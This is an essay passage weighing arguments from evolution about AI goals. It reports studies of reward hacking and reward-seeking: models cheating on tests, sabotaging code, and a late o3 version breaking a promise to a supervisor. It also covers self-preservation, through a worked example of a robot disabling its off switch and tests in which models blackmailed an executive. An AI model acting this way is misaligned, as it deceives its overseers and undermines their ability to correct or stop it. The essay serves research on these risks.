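1. Many different goals would make an AI behave well during training.
2. Only a few of them are goals its developers would be happy with.
3. So training will probably produce one of the others.

The third step follows only if training is about equally likely to produce each goal. In a 2024 essay, Pope and the AI researcher Nora Belrose attacked this assumption by applying the same reasoning to a question with a known answer. Suppose a network has learned to label a set of training photographs as cats or dogs, and we show it 20 new ones. There are

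2²⁰ = 1,048,576

ways to label the new photographs, all compatible with a perfect score on the old ones, and just one of them is entirely correct. By counting, the network has about one chance in a million of getting all 20 right. Real networks often do very well on new photographs, so something about training must favour the right answers.

Evan Hubinger, who led the paper that introduced mesa-optimizers, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the programs or parameter settings that could produce each behaviour. Counting this way makes some behaviours much more likely than others and gives simple rules more weight. One standard scheme gives a program *n* bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program with 20 extra bits counts about a millionth as much. A rule for recognizing cats is far shorter than a list of arbitrary labels, which explains why networks succeed on new photographs.

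That is a good defence of counting in general, but it makes the argument about goals depend on how training works. The question is now whether training favours bad goals, for instance because they are simpler than the intended ones, and the number of bad goals no longer matters much.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the original argument to a creationist one. Creationists calculate that the odds of a working protein forming by chance are as low as 1 in 10¹⁵⁰, and conclude that evolution can't have produced it. But evolution modifies existing proteins rather than assembling them from scratch. The proteins that let us see red and green, for example, are about 96% identical, so one could arise from the other through a few changes. Gyges finds the same mistake in Yudkowsky's remark that, in a space of minds a million bits wide, any claim about all minds has two to the power of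 a million chances to be false. Gyges argues that "we are not drawing at random, we are searching from where we are," because developers start from human data and existing systems.

Gyges is right that the size of this space reveals very little about what developers will build. The essay also maintains that the case for AI catastrophe depends entirely on that size, which is much less clear. Part of Gyges's evidence is that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls good outcomes "vanishingly unlikely". Gyges treats this as a technical term from probability theory, but in ordinary English it means "extremely unlikely". There is also a reason to worry about AI goals that doesn't depend on the size of the space. If two goals produce the same behaviour throughout training, rewarding that behaviour won't favour one over the other, and developers may end up with either. This justifies uncertainty,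 but not near-certainty in a bad result. Gyges accepts that careless developers could still cause a disaster.

### A worked example

Pope thinks people should learn from evolution indirectly. They would build a causal model of human evolution and another of AI development, use what happened to humans to revise their beliefs about factors in both, and see what those beliefs predict for AI. But there are several rival models of human evolution, and a forecaster can only give each a weight.

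The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose the chance of a sudden jump in AI would be 10% if human history were irrelevant, and 50% if the mechanism behind the human jump also operates in AI. Let *w* be the probability that it does. The forecast is then

*w* × 50% + (1 − *w*) × 10%

Raising *w* from 5% to 30%, with nothing else changed, almost doubles the forecast, from 12% to 22%. Not knowing the mechanism doesn't help a forecaster choose *w*, and one who has no idea what it should be can only say that the answer lies between 10% and 50%.

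The mechanism could also make a jump less likely. If Pope is right, humans leapt ahead by escaping a limitation that AI never had, so AI can't make sudden progress by escaping it. Suppose this would lower the chance of a jump to 2%.

| Weight on a mechanism that raises the chance to 50% | Weight on one that lowers it to 2% | Weight on neither | Chance of a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 70% | 22% |
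| 5% | 0% | 95% | 12% |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | about 20% |
| 5% | 50% | 45% | 8% |

The last forecast is below the original 10%, so even the direction in which evolution should move us depends on the weights.

In the third row, equal weights on the two mechanisms double the forecast. This happens because the starting point is low, not because uncertainty is itself evidence for a jump. The first mechanism would raise the 10% chance by 40 points and the second would lower it by only 8, so the second must be five times as likely as the first to cancel it out. If the starting point were 50%, and the mechanisms moved it to 90% or 10%, equal weights would leave it unchanged.

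We need evidence about the weights, and some of it is available. The archaeological record, for example, lowers the weight on explanations that rely on a single event. Experiments could show whether useful techniques spread and improve among AI agents without human help, which bears on Kulveit's threshold. Norton likewise advises reducing the risk of error in inductive inference in general by learning more facts. The weight on evolution also matters less as people learn more about AI directly, because they can revise the 10% itself.

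### Forecasts and precautions

People often act on possibilities they think are unlikely. Someone who finds a gun should handle it as if it were loaded, even if they think it is probably empty, because doing so takes almost no effort and a mistake could kill someone.

A simple calculation shows when the weights matter for such decisions. Suppose that a sudden jump in AI would do 100 units of damage if nobody had prepared, and that preparing would prevent all of it. Preparing is worth the cost if

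chance of a jump × 100 > cost of preparing

If preparing costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 100, it is worth doing when the chance of that loss is above 1%. People whose forecasts are 8%, 12% and 22% should all agree to do it, without first settling what happened to early humans. If preparing costs 15 units, only the person at 22% should do it. Uncertainty about the human jump is therefore no reason to skip cheap precautions, such as testing models for unexpected abilities before release, but it gives much weaker support for expensive ones.

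A precaution also has to suit the danger, unlike the armour beside the wheels in Pope's parable. People who know only that AI could make a jump like the human one don't know which signs to watch for, because those depend on what caused the human jump. If the cause was better transmission of knowledge, they should watch how much models retain from one session to the next. If it was ideas spreading by themselves, they should watch what AI agents pass to one another.

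People also can't prepare for everything they can't rule out, because there are too many possibilities and some call for opposite measures. Under the screening test, a possibility deserves some attention if there is a specific reason to take it seriously. Kulveit's threshold passes because he describes how it could work and AI agents do exchange ideas. The test excludes the magic string of 128 bits, which he offers only as a thought experiment.

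### Neural networks as a test case

In 2008 people argued about whether neural networks could produce intelligence, though nobody knew how the networks would do it. Because we now know what happened, we can use this case to test these distinctions.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, describes meeting a man who admired neural networks because they solve problems although "we don't have any idea how they do it". Yudkowsky answered that ignorance is "a fact about your state of mind", not about the thing you don't understand, so it can't be what makes the networks work. In a companion piece from the same year, he attacked the idea that networks would become intelligent because they resemble brains. He compared this to an alchemist coating lead with lemon glaze in the hope of turning it into gold, since gold is yellow too. He thought anyone who expected a network to be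 intelligent should be able to explain why without mentioning brains.

This holds up very well as a criticism of an analogy. Earthworms have neurons, so having neurons, or something like them, doesn't make a system intelligent. In Bartha's terms, people had not shown which features of the brain are connected with intelligence, or that artificial networks have them. Later successes did not repair the argument, because a network trained only on chess moves could not hold a conversation, however much its design resembled a brain.

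But Yudkowsky went further. He listed five ways in which people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence:

- run the best neural network algorithms on a computer as fast as the brain
- wait for the internet to become complex enough
- give a computer a huge number of common-sense facts
- copy a human brain piece by piece
- evolve an AI

He wrote that the last two would eventually work, even if evolving an AI meant simulating "a quintillion planets". He did not say this about the first three, and argued that without insight such hopes "tend to be unjustified". In the comments, he listed the belief that "mysterious algorithms can work" among the older ways of thinking that he said the field should have abandoned.

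Modern AI came mostly from a version of the first method, combined with an enormous amount of human text. Researchers trained larger and larger networks without a theory of intelligence, and they still can't fully explain how those networks work.

Readers disagree about whether Yudkowsky was wrong. His critics say he confidently dismissed the approach that succeeded, and that this was a serious mistake for someone whose AI forecasts many people trust. His defenders reply that he rejected only a bad argument for neural networks, and that his main worry was safety, since people who don't understand an AI have no reason to expect it to behave well.

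The defenders are right about his explicit argument, and he was reasoning soundly from what he didn't know when he made his point about safety. He told the man that he couldn't predict a good outcome, and saying so doesn't require predicting a bad one. But the critics are right about the impression he gave. A reader in 2008 would have come away thinking that large neural networks were a poor bet, when his argument showed only that one reason for optimism was bad.

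His own principle explains the error. He could not see how networks would produce intelligence, but that was a fact about his state of mind and not evidence that they wouldn't. He warned that people who don't understand intelligence often believe they have "positive knowledge of intractability". He was criticizing people who thought intelligence was too hard to understand, but the warning applies equally to those who thought it was too hard to build without understanding it.

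He also underestimated how far people can get by experiment. In 1783 the Montgolfier brothers flew a balloon lifted by hot air, though they believed the smoke was lifting it. Hanson raised a related doubt in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, suggesting that some systems may be a mass of details with no powerful insight to find, and asking how often great insights occur.

A better forecast in 2008 would have been based on what networks could already do and how quickly they improved with more data and computing power, not on the brain. The resemblance to brains was a reason to try larger networks, much as the resemblance between sparks and lightning was a reason for Franklin to put up a metal rod. Researchers had to build the larger networks to learn whether they would work.

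## Human departure from genetic fitness as evidence about the goals of AI

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies, yet very few people try to have as many descendants as they can. They use contraception, they adopt, and they spend money on holidays that could have gone towards another baby. Many AI safety researchers treat this as a warning about machines. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

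1. Evolution selected our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans don't pursue genetic fitness. They pursue things that used to go along with it, such as sex, sweet food and status, even where these no longer increase it.
3. Training selects a neural network's parameters in a similar way, by how well the network scores on a measure its developers chose.
4. So training an AI on a goal need not make the AI hold that goal.

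Some people draw much stronger conclusions than step 4, for instance that an AI will almost certainly have goals its developers would hate. Most of the dispute is about whether human history supports conclusions that strong.

### Where the argument comes from

Hubinger and colleagues gave the argument a technical form in their 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers. They used the term *inner alignment* for the problem of making a learner's own goal match the measure that selected it. They also explained why evolution would produce a mismatch. A baby that stubs its toe feels pain and learns not to do it again. If the baby cared only about genetic fitness, it would have to work out that a sore toe makes it harder to find food, and that hungry people raise fewer children. Pain is a far simpler guide, and it served fitness well in our ancestors' world. A *proxy* is a goal, such as avoiding pain, that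 a learner pursues in place of something the goal used to go along with.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) turned the possibility into a forecast, claiming that training hard on a measure, even an exact and simple one, doesn't by itself produce an AI that pursues it. In a passage that Byrnes quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Yudkowsky also explained why an AI's abilities should hold up better than its goals in new circumstances. When an AI holds a false belief, reality "hits back" because the AI's predictions fail, and training corrects the belief. If its goal merely coincides with the intended one during training, nothing fails, so there is nothing to correct. Soares argued similarly that year that humans didn't start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes once they learned how heredity works. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried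 to replace their enjoyment of food with a calculation of fitness.

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). peralice's *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage from their side of the debate, according to which hardly anyone values genetic fitness for itself and people instead value proxies such as friendship, love and family. The book's website acknowledges deep differences between AIs and evolved species but keeps the comparison with biology.

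### What corresponds to what

Step 3 compares evolution to training. Since 2021, Byrnes has argued that training instead corresponds to the learning a person does in a lifetime. In his comparison, the genome is like the code that engineers write to train a program, such as one that plays Pac-Man. Evolution is like an automated search over a few settings, such as the layout of the network, and developers may not do that search at all.

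Developers also search by hand, by keeping the training methods that work and dropping the rest. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) models such a search with the mathematics of population genetics. Training recipes take the place of organisms, and a recipe is more likely to reach the next round if its models do well in evaluations. Such selection can go wrong too, for instance when a recipe improves the score on a proxy but makes the model worse at its intended task.

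If AI training corresponds to the learning a person does in a lifetime, the human case illustrates a different failure. A brain learns from signals such as pain, sweetness and the company of other people, not from genetic fitness. So people who ignore their fitness haven't departed from anything their brains were trained on. The mismatch arose earlier, when evolution produced signals that were only proxies for fitness. A developer with that problem can try to choose better rewards, but with the problem Hubinger and colleagues described, an AI might learn the wrong goal even if the rewards measured the right one perfectly.

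Byrnes's story replaces evolution with a designer, Ev, who wants humans to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm, an aversion to injury, a taste for sugar and many other drives, all for sensible reasons. She tests groups of them in Africa 100,000 years ago, makes some adjustments and leaves. When she comes back, people are studying the position of Jupiter to learn their fortunes. They take drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them, and they stay indoors playing a video game because it satisfies the drive she meant to make them explore their surroundings.

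Byrnes sees a pattern in these surprises. As technology improves, people tend to find things, such as ice cream and social media, that satisfy their innate drives more directly than anything in the test environment did. He doesn't claim that everyone ends up chasing reward for its own sake. He doesn't want to take cocaine, for example, even though it would trigger his brain's reward system.

| What corresponds to AI training | What the human case then illustrates | What a developer might learn |
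|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Selection by one measure produced minds with other goals | Even a perfect measure may not produce the intended goal |
| A lifetime's learning, with the genome as code | The genome never rewarded fitness itself | Choosing what to reward is difficult, and the design of the learner won't settle its goals |
| A lifetime's learning, with Ev in the place of the programmers | Drives that worked in testing had unforeseen results once people had changed their world | Expect surprises from an AI that can invent new options, even if it did well in tests |

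The match between evolution and training is the weakest of the three. Natural selection does learn in a sense. *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection* (McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that populations acquire information about their environment, and do so more efficiently than comparable processes when the environment is complex. But a population stores what it learns in genes, which have to build a new brain for each individual, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts the network that will later act.

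That difference matters a lot for goals. As peralice points out, it's probably impossible to write a genome that reliably makes adults want something as abstract as genetic fitness, whatever environment they grow up in, so evolution's failure to find one means little. The failure would matter if developers tried to give an AI its goals only by choosing the network's layout and settings, but none do.

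Ev's situation is closer to a developer's, except that she left humans alone for 100,000 years, while developers can test an AI before release, watch it at work and retrain it. Byrnes agrees that this difference is important, but he doubts that testing before release can give much confidence, because nobody can test how an AI will respond to options it hasn't yet invented. Supervision during use could help much more, if people can keep up with what the AI is doing.

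### Whether modern humans are the same system

The argument usually treats our ancestors' environment as training and the modern world as deployment, when people use the finished system. Pope objects in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that nobody trained humans in one environment and then moved them to the other. Every brain starts fresh and learns throughout life, so a child who grows up with supermarkets and smartphones is a new training run on new data. That she behaves differently from a hunter-gatherer is no more surprising than that a network trained on chess plays differently from a copy trained on draughts.

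Some people did go from one environment to the other within a lifetime. The contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, and many of the women who first took it had grown up without it, so they were trained systems in new circumstances. Their case still doesn't support step 2, because their brains had never trained on fitness. They took the pill for the sake of things their brains had learned to value, such as time, money, health and the children they already had.

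Pope attributes the mismatch between human goals and genetic fitness to the fact that evolution never corrects what people learn during their lifetimes, even when a child learns to want something that will reduce its fitness. Developers, by contrast, can reward or penalize a network's own behaviour millions of times. Pope thinks that what people learn to value in a lifetime is a better guide to AI than evolution is, although he calls that an absurdly low bar.

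This rules out human history as an example of what happens when a trained system meets new inputs. It weakens the story of Ev much less. The drives she chose had consequences she didn't foresee, which could have happened even if all her humans had learned exactly as she designed them to.

### Whether fitness was the target

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, criticised step 1 in 2023, arguing that selection targets particular traits and that fitness measures how strongly it favours them. English peppered moths were mostly pale until factory soot blackened the trees. Dark moths then became common, and when the air cleared, pale ones took over again. The genes for the favoured colour had the highest fitness at each stage, but the same would be true if a breeder had been picking out moths of that colour, and we would say the breeder was selecting for colour rather than fitness.

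On this view, evolution selected humans to want sex, to want children, to want to look after them and to want many other things, and most people still want all of these. People also weighed children against other concerns long before modern contraception, since foraging societies limited the size of families, sometimes by infanticide. Sotala argues that humans have a mixture of desires because selection kept favouring different traits, and concludes optimistically that if developers train an AI consistently for one thing, it should pursue that thing more reliably than humans pursue anything they were selected to want.

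There are two good replies. The first is that the moths' colour wasn't arbitrary, because birds ate whichever moths stood out against the bark. Survival and reproduction explain all the changes of colour, while "selection for paleness" explains only some of them. The second is that the argument never required new desires. People have the same taste for sugar as their ancestors, but it led their ancestors to ripe fruit and can now lead people to a sweetener with no calories. An AI might likewise keep the same goal and behave well only as long as doing so was the best way to achieve it.

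Sotala agrees that a goal can stop serving its original purpose, so developers can't assume that a goal they have trained will keep producing the behaviour they wanted. But he rejects the claim that human history gives a strong reason to expect an AI to stray so far that its behaviour becomes unrecognizable. This distinction seems right. Humans are only one species and still want much of what their ancestors wanted, so their history can show that drift is possible but not that it will usually be extreme.

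peralice adds a correction about genes. If fitness meant making as many copies as possible of a DNA molecule, an animal could raise its fitness by packing spare copies of its genome into every cell. Animals don't do this, because selection favours the spread of inherited traits, whatever molecule carries them. Someone who wants children who take after them therefore does want something close to what selection favours, even if they have never given a thought to DNA. But wanting two or three such children is very different from wanting as many as possible.

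### Whether humans have done badly by evolution's standard

Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace deny that humans are an example of failure. In Byrnes's summary, they argue that humans have not gone extinct, that most people still want children, and that their descendants may one day settle other planets. The human population has grown from fewer than 10 million before farming to more than 8 billion today.

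Population is the wrong measure, though. Biologists usually compare an individual's fitness with that of others in the same species, so the average doesn't rise when everyone has more children. Individuals pass up enormous gains in fitness. Byrnes remarks that if people explicitly wanted genetic fitness, they would bid their life savings for the chance to become sperm donors. A man who has two children and could have had a hundred through a clinic has forgone 98% of his possible children, even though having them would have required very little of him.

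Falling birth rates in many countries also count against Cannell and Grace. A population stays steady at about 2.1 births per woman. If the rate stayed at 1.5, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before, and after ten generations the population would be 3% to 4% of its original size. The rate probably would change, because evolution hasn't stopped and any inherited tendency to want more children would spread. peralice sees no more reason to extrapolate the decline indefinitely than there once was to extrapolate the growth. peralice also suggests that people with a stronger drive to reproduce might never have built the industrial economy that made a population of billions possible, though this is hard to test, as peralice more or less concedes.

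One reader of peralice's essay thought humans are doing "way better than chance but way worse than the optimum" at spreading their genes, and that whether to call this aligned is a matter of interpretation. For AI, the interpretation depends on what developers are willing to accept. An AI that cared about human welfare the way people care about spreading their genes would want some humans around and would be fond of particular ones, but it would often put other projects first and might take steps to limit the number of humans. Even if Cannell and Grace are entirely right about human genes, few people would want to live under such an AI.

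Soares and Yudkowsky rely heavily on the fact that people who understand genetic fitness still don't pursue it. This may be the part of the human case that applies least well to AI, though it is the most striking. Evolution built human drives around simpler things long before anyone had the concept of genetic fitness. A language model, by contrast, is trained on text about human ethics, the law and the stated aims of AI companies before the later stages of its training, so those stages can attach a goal to concepts the model already has.

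The AI researcher Beren Millidge finds this encouraging, as does Pope. People find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it, so an AI that learns their preferences can apply them to things nobody yet knows how to do. Byrnes gives the example that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against it. But he worries that an AI could know exactly what people want and still not be robustly motivated to do it, especially after its own discoveries had changed its options and its way of thinking.

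### From the coin to the grader

A model that has read about human values has also read about how developers train models, so it has a concept of its own score. Experiments can test whether it comes to care about that score, and peralice thinks they have made the comparison with evolution obsolete. It's reasonable to estimate a war's casualties from the average of past wars before it starts, but once it is under way, almost any report from the front is more informative. Similarly, people who wanted to know in 2005 what goals training would produce had little evidence except broad analogies, but now they can train a network and look.

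In the best-known early results, from 2022, Langosco and colleagues, and separately Shah and colleagues, described an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a simple video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran to the right, past the coin if necessary. It jumped over obstacles as well as before, so its ability carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not. This is a small version of what Yudkowsky had predicted, and an obvious remedy is to vary the coin's position during training.

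Later models learned more troublesome proxies. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) trained language models on four games, each with a loophole, and the models often learned to exploit it without being told to. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems routinely cheat, for example by writing the expected test results into a program instead of making it work. Cheating can also lead to other bad behaviour. In one experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to attempt sabotage, including in the study's own code.

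Cheating alone doesn't show what a model is trying to achieve. The model may have learned a trick that happened to work, or it may be trying to score well with its grader, the automated process that evaluates its output. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. It's hard to detect because a model trying to score well and one trying to do what its developers intend will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

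The researchers therefore set the two against each other, in three steps:

1. They wrote thousands of fake articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers one thing and the users or developers prefer the opposite, and trained a copy of the model on them.
2. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared the results.

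The measure is the difference between two rates:

gap = (rate of the behaviour when the grader favours it) − (rate when the grader opposes it)

In both cases the other party takes the opposite side. For example, if one copy puts text in double quotation marks in 80% of programs and the other does so in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. If the copies followed the users instead, the gap would be negative. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a different party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model was trained to please.

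They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader than earlier ones did. The versions differed much less when the choice was between users and developers, with no grader involved.

Another test concerned honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task turned out to be impossible without it.

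| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader wanted the task finished roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. The late version almost always kept its word when it thought honesty would score well, so it could easily have got an excellent result on an ordinary test of honesty.

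### How general the result is

OpenAI never released these versions, and all the tests resembled the programming tasks on which developers train models most heavily. The documents also had unintended effects. In the early version, both sets made the model break fewer promises, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often. The method also can't distinguish a model that pursues a high score for its own sake from one that pursues it for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification.

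The effect also varies between models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, compares two open models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The gap rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and moved far less in the other. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect.

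One hypothesis is that varied training favours reward-seeking. If a model trains on a hundred kinds of task, a trick that works on one kind is reinforced only there, while a habit of working out what the grader will reward can be reinforced on all hundred. *Physics of RL* finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that sufficiently varied training makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. The starting point also matters, according to *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, because training tends to amplify whichever strategies a model happens to try early. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so researchers may soon be able to check such explanations in full-sized models.

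Training can also spread traits that developers want. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that call for truthfulness and similar traits improved a model's behaviour on several other tests of alignment. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one open model, including better behaviour when someone tried to talk the model into a harmful persona. Their results on other models were much weaker, which they attribute mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

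### The argument without evolution

Another reader of peralice's essay restated the argument without referring to biology. If developers adjust a very large system until it scores well, they can't tell from the score how the system achieves it, so they can't safely infer what the system will do in unfamiliar circumstances. The coin experiment is enough to establish this. Pope's objection doesn't apply to that experiment, since the researchers trained a single network and then moved it to new levels.

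The human case is misleading about what goes wrong, because "the goal of training" can mean two things for AI but only one for evolution. AI developers have an intention, such as an honest assistant, and a measure that stands in for it, such as a grader's score. Evolution has only the measure. Humans ended up caring about proxies for that measure rather than the measure itself, so someone who expected AI to follow the same pattern would predict that models won't care about their scores. The late version of o3 appears to have moved towards caring about them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses the biological word for a wider family of motives that centre on doing well in training. o3 departed from the developers' intention, which has no counterpart in natural selection, though it does in the story of Ev.

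Moving the coin during training corrects an agent that has learned to run to the right, but not a model that seeks reward, because that model will go wherever the developers put the coin as long as it believes it is being graded. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues expect wider training to be an insufficient remedy, and they recommend looking for reward-seeking during training.

The experiments do not support the claim that an AI's goals will almost certainly be disastrous. Their results vary between models and depend on developers' choices. The experiments also leave out what surprised Ev most, since none of the models spent generations changing its own surroundings, as people did with farms, cities and medicine. Humans are still the only learners that have done this, so the human case remains relevant to AI systems that work for long periods without supervision, even though it is a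 poor guide to what training puts into them.

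## Whether AI systems will have drives for survival and dominance

People also use evolution to argue that AI will lack some human drives. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, Steven Pinker compares the fear of an AI takeover to a worry that jet planes, having surpassed eagles at flying, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. He argues that intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and that it doesn't supply the goal. Humans crave power, in his account, because natural selection, a competitive process, shaped them. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he accuses people who imagine AI catastrophes of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

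In their 2019 *Scientific American* article "Don't Fear the Terminator", the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that AI never needed to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that makes animals try to dominate others. They say that intelligence, like horns, can help an animal dominate but doesn't make it want to.

Most arguments from evolution to AI rely on a likeness between the two. This one relies on a difference:

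- Humans went through natural selection, which gave them drives for survival and dominance.
- AI systems did not go through natural selection.
- So AI systems need not have these drives.

The argument that AI is not shaped by natural selection removes one reason to expect it to have drives for survival and dominance. It doesn't show that AI will lack them unless natural selection is the only way to get them. Critics have proposed other sources for these drives, and have also argued that AI does undergo selection.

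### Survival as a means to other goals

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and Bostrom a few years later, that a machine could try to survive without any instinct for it, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and has plenty of resources. A system designed to prove theorems and one designed to sell shoes will both fail if someone switches them off too early. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version: "You can’t fetch coffee if you’re dead." Bostrom calls survival and gaining resources *convergent instrumental goals*. They are instrumental because they are means to other goals, and convergent because very different goals lead to them.

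Suppose a robot values a delivered coffee at 1 and everything else at 0, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves its off switch alone, its expected value is 0.9. If it can disable the switch without risking the delivery, its expected value is 1. A robot that plans perfectly for this goal will therefore disable the switch, even though it has no fear of death.

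In an online debate about the 2019 article, LeCun answered that the robot's interest in survival would vanish once it had delivered the coffee, and that only very foolish designers would leave safeguards out of its goal. In the example, a penalty of 0.2 for touching the switch reduces the value of disabling it to 0.8, so the robot leaves it alone, but a penalty of 0.05 would be too small. LeCun's answer works if developers foresee what they need to penalize and the system adopts the goal they specify. These conditions make it much less reassuring than the claim that machines lack such drives because they didn't evolve.

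Omohundro and Bostrom also assume that the system plans towards goals in the world and understands that people might stop it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who wrote the Quillette article, objects that their argument depends on contested ideas about how thinking and motivation are connected. The argument also seems stronger for survival than for dominance. A system has to keep running to finish almost any task, but seizing power is risky, and a system that can get what it needs by asking has less reason to try.

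Language models could also acquire such drives from their training text, because it was written by people, who did evolve. A model that imitates how people write about death might protect itself without calculating that survival serves a goal. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to replace them. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options. The results show that a system can act to preserve itself without having evolved to do so, but they don't show whether the models were pursuing a goal or playing a familiar role.

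### Hendrycks's argument from selection

*Pinker on machine intelligence safety*, a 2016 blog post, criticized Pinker for ignoring cultural evolution. Technologies also vary and compete, and people copy some more than others. Dan Hendrycks based a forecast on this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Because companies and armed forces compete, he expects them to hand more and more work to whichever AI systems perform best, and selection to shape those systems as it shapes animals. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, says that selection often favours "selfish" traits. For AI, it defines these as traits that expand the systems' influence at the expense of humans.

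The claim that AI systems undergo selection applies a general theory that came from biology, rather than an analogy with living things. Natural selection operates on anything that meets Lewontin's three conditions, and we can check whether AI systems do. Similarly, someone can use the formula for compound interest to predict the growth of bacteria without claiming that bacteria resemble money. They only have to check that the bacteria increase by a fixed percentage in each period.

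| Condition | Wolves | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Some have longer legs than others | Models differ, and so do the instructions and tools that people give them |
| Inheritance | Cubs get their parents' genes | Copies of a model are identical, and developers reuse code and data in its successors |
| Differential success | Wolves with longer legs raise more cubs | People run more copies of some systems, and build later ones on them |

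AI systems meet all three conditions for natural selection, so they are subject to at least some selection. But the conditions imply only that some traits will spread, not which ones. The claim that selection often favours selfish traits is a generalization from living things. It applies to AI only if the traits that get an AI system copied are like those that help an animal reproduce, so Hendrycks does need an analogy for this step.

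A selfish trait in this sense also needn't involve a drive. The *Overview* counts AIs as selfish if they help people build smarter but less interpretable AIs, because people then have less control. Such a system might spread without any wish for power.

### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price found a way to separate two causes of change in a population. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) writes his equation as

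Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) + ⟨*w* Δ*z*⟩

In words, the change in a trait's average value equals the effect of selection plus the effect of transmission. Here *z* is an individual's value for the trait, and *w* is its relative fitness, the number of copies it leaves divided by the population's average. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. Δ*z* is the average trait value of an individual's copies minus the individual's own value, and the angle brackets denote the population average.

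For example, suppose 20% of AI agents have some trait, and people copy those agents 1.5 times as often as the rest. Let *z* be 1 for agents with the trait and 0 for the others.

1. If each of the others leaves one copy, the average number of copies is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1.
2. The carriers' relative fitness is 1.5 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 1.364.
3. The covariance is the average of *w* × *z* minus the product of the two averages, or 0.2 × 1.364 − 1 × 0.2 ≈ 0.073.
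4. If all copies are exact, the transmission term is zero, so the carriers' share rises from 20% to 27.3%.

At the same rate, the share would reach about 65% after five rounds and 94% after ten.

Developers can change this result through either term. If they find the trait and remove it from 10% of the carriers' copies, the transmission term is 0.2 × 1.364 × (−0.1) ≈ −0.027, and the share rises only to 24.5%. If they remove it from more than a third of those copies in every round, the trait becomes rarer even though selection favours it. If they instead copy carriers half as often as other agents, the share falls from 20% to 11.1% in one round.

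The equation holds for every population because it follows from the definitions of its terms, so it can't be used alone to predict whether selfish traits will spread. That prediction also requires knowing how often and how faithfully people copy the agents that have those traits.

### Domesticated or feral

Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but they use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in which evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents take more control of it. AI developers can select for obedience, as farmers have bred animals for docility. Competition between companies might even favor obedience, since few customers want a product that defies them. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks, however, that AI systems which "went feral", reproducing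 by themselves without human supervision, could be a grave danger.

*Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, drew a similar distinction in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. It contrasts "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for selection and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. It warns that AI able to evolve in this way may come soon.

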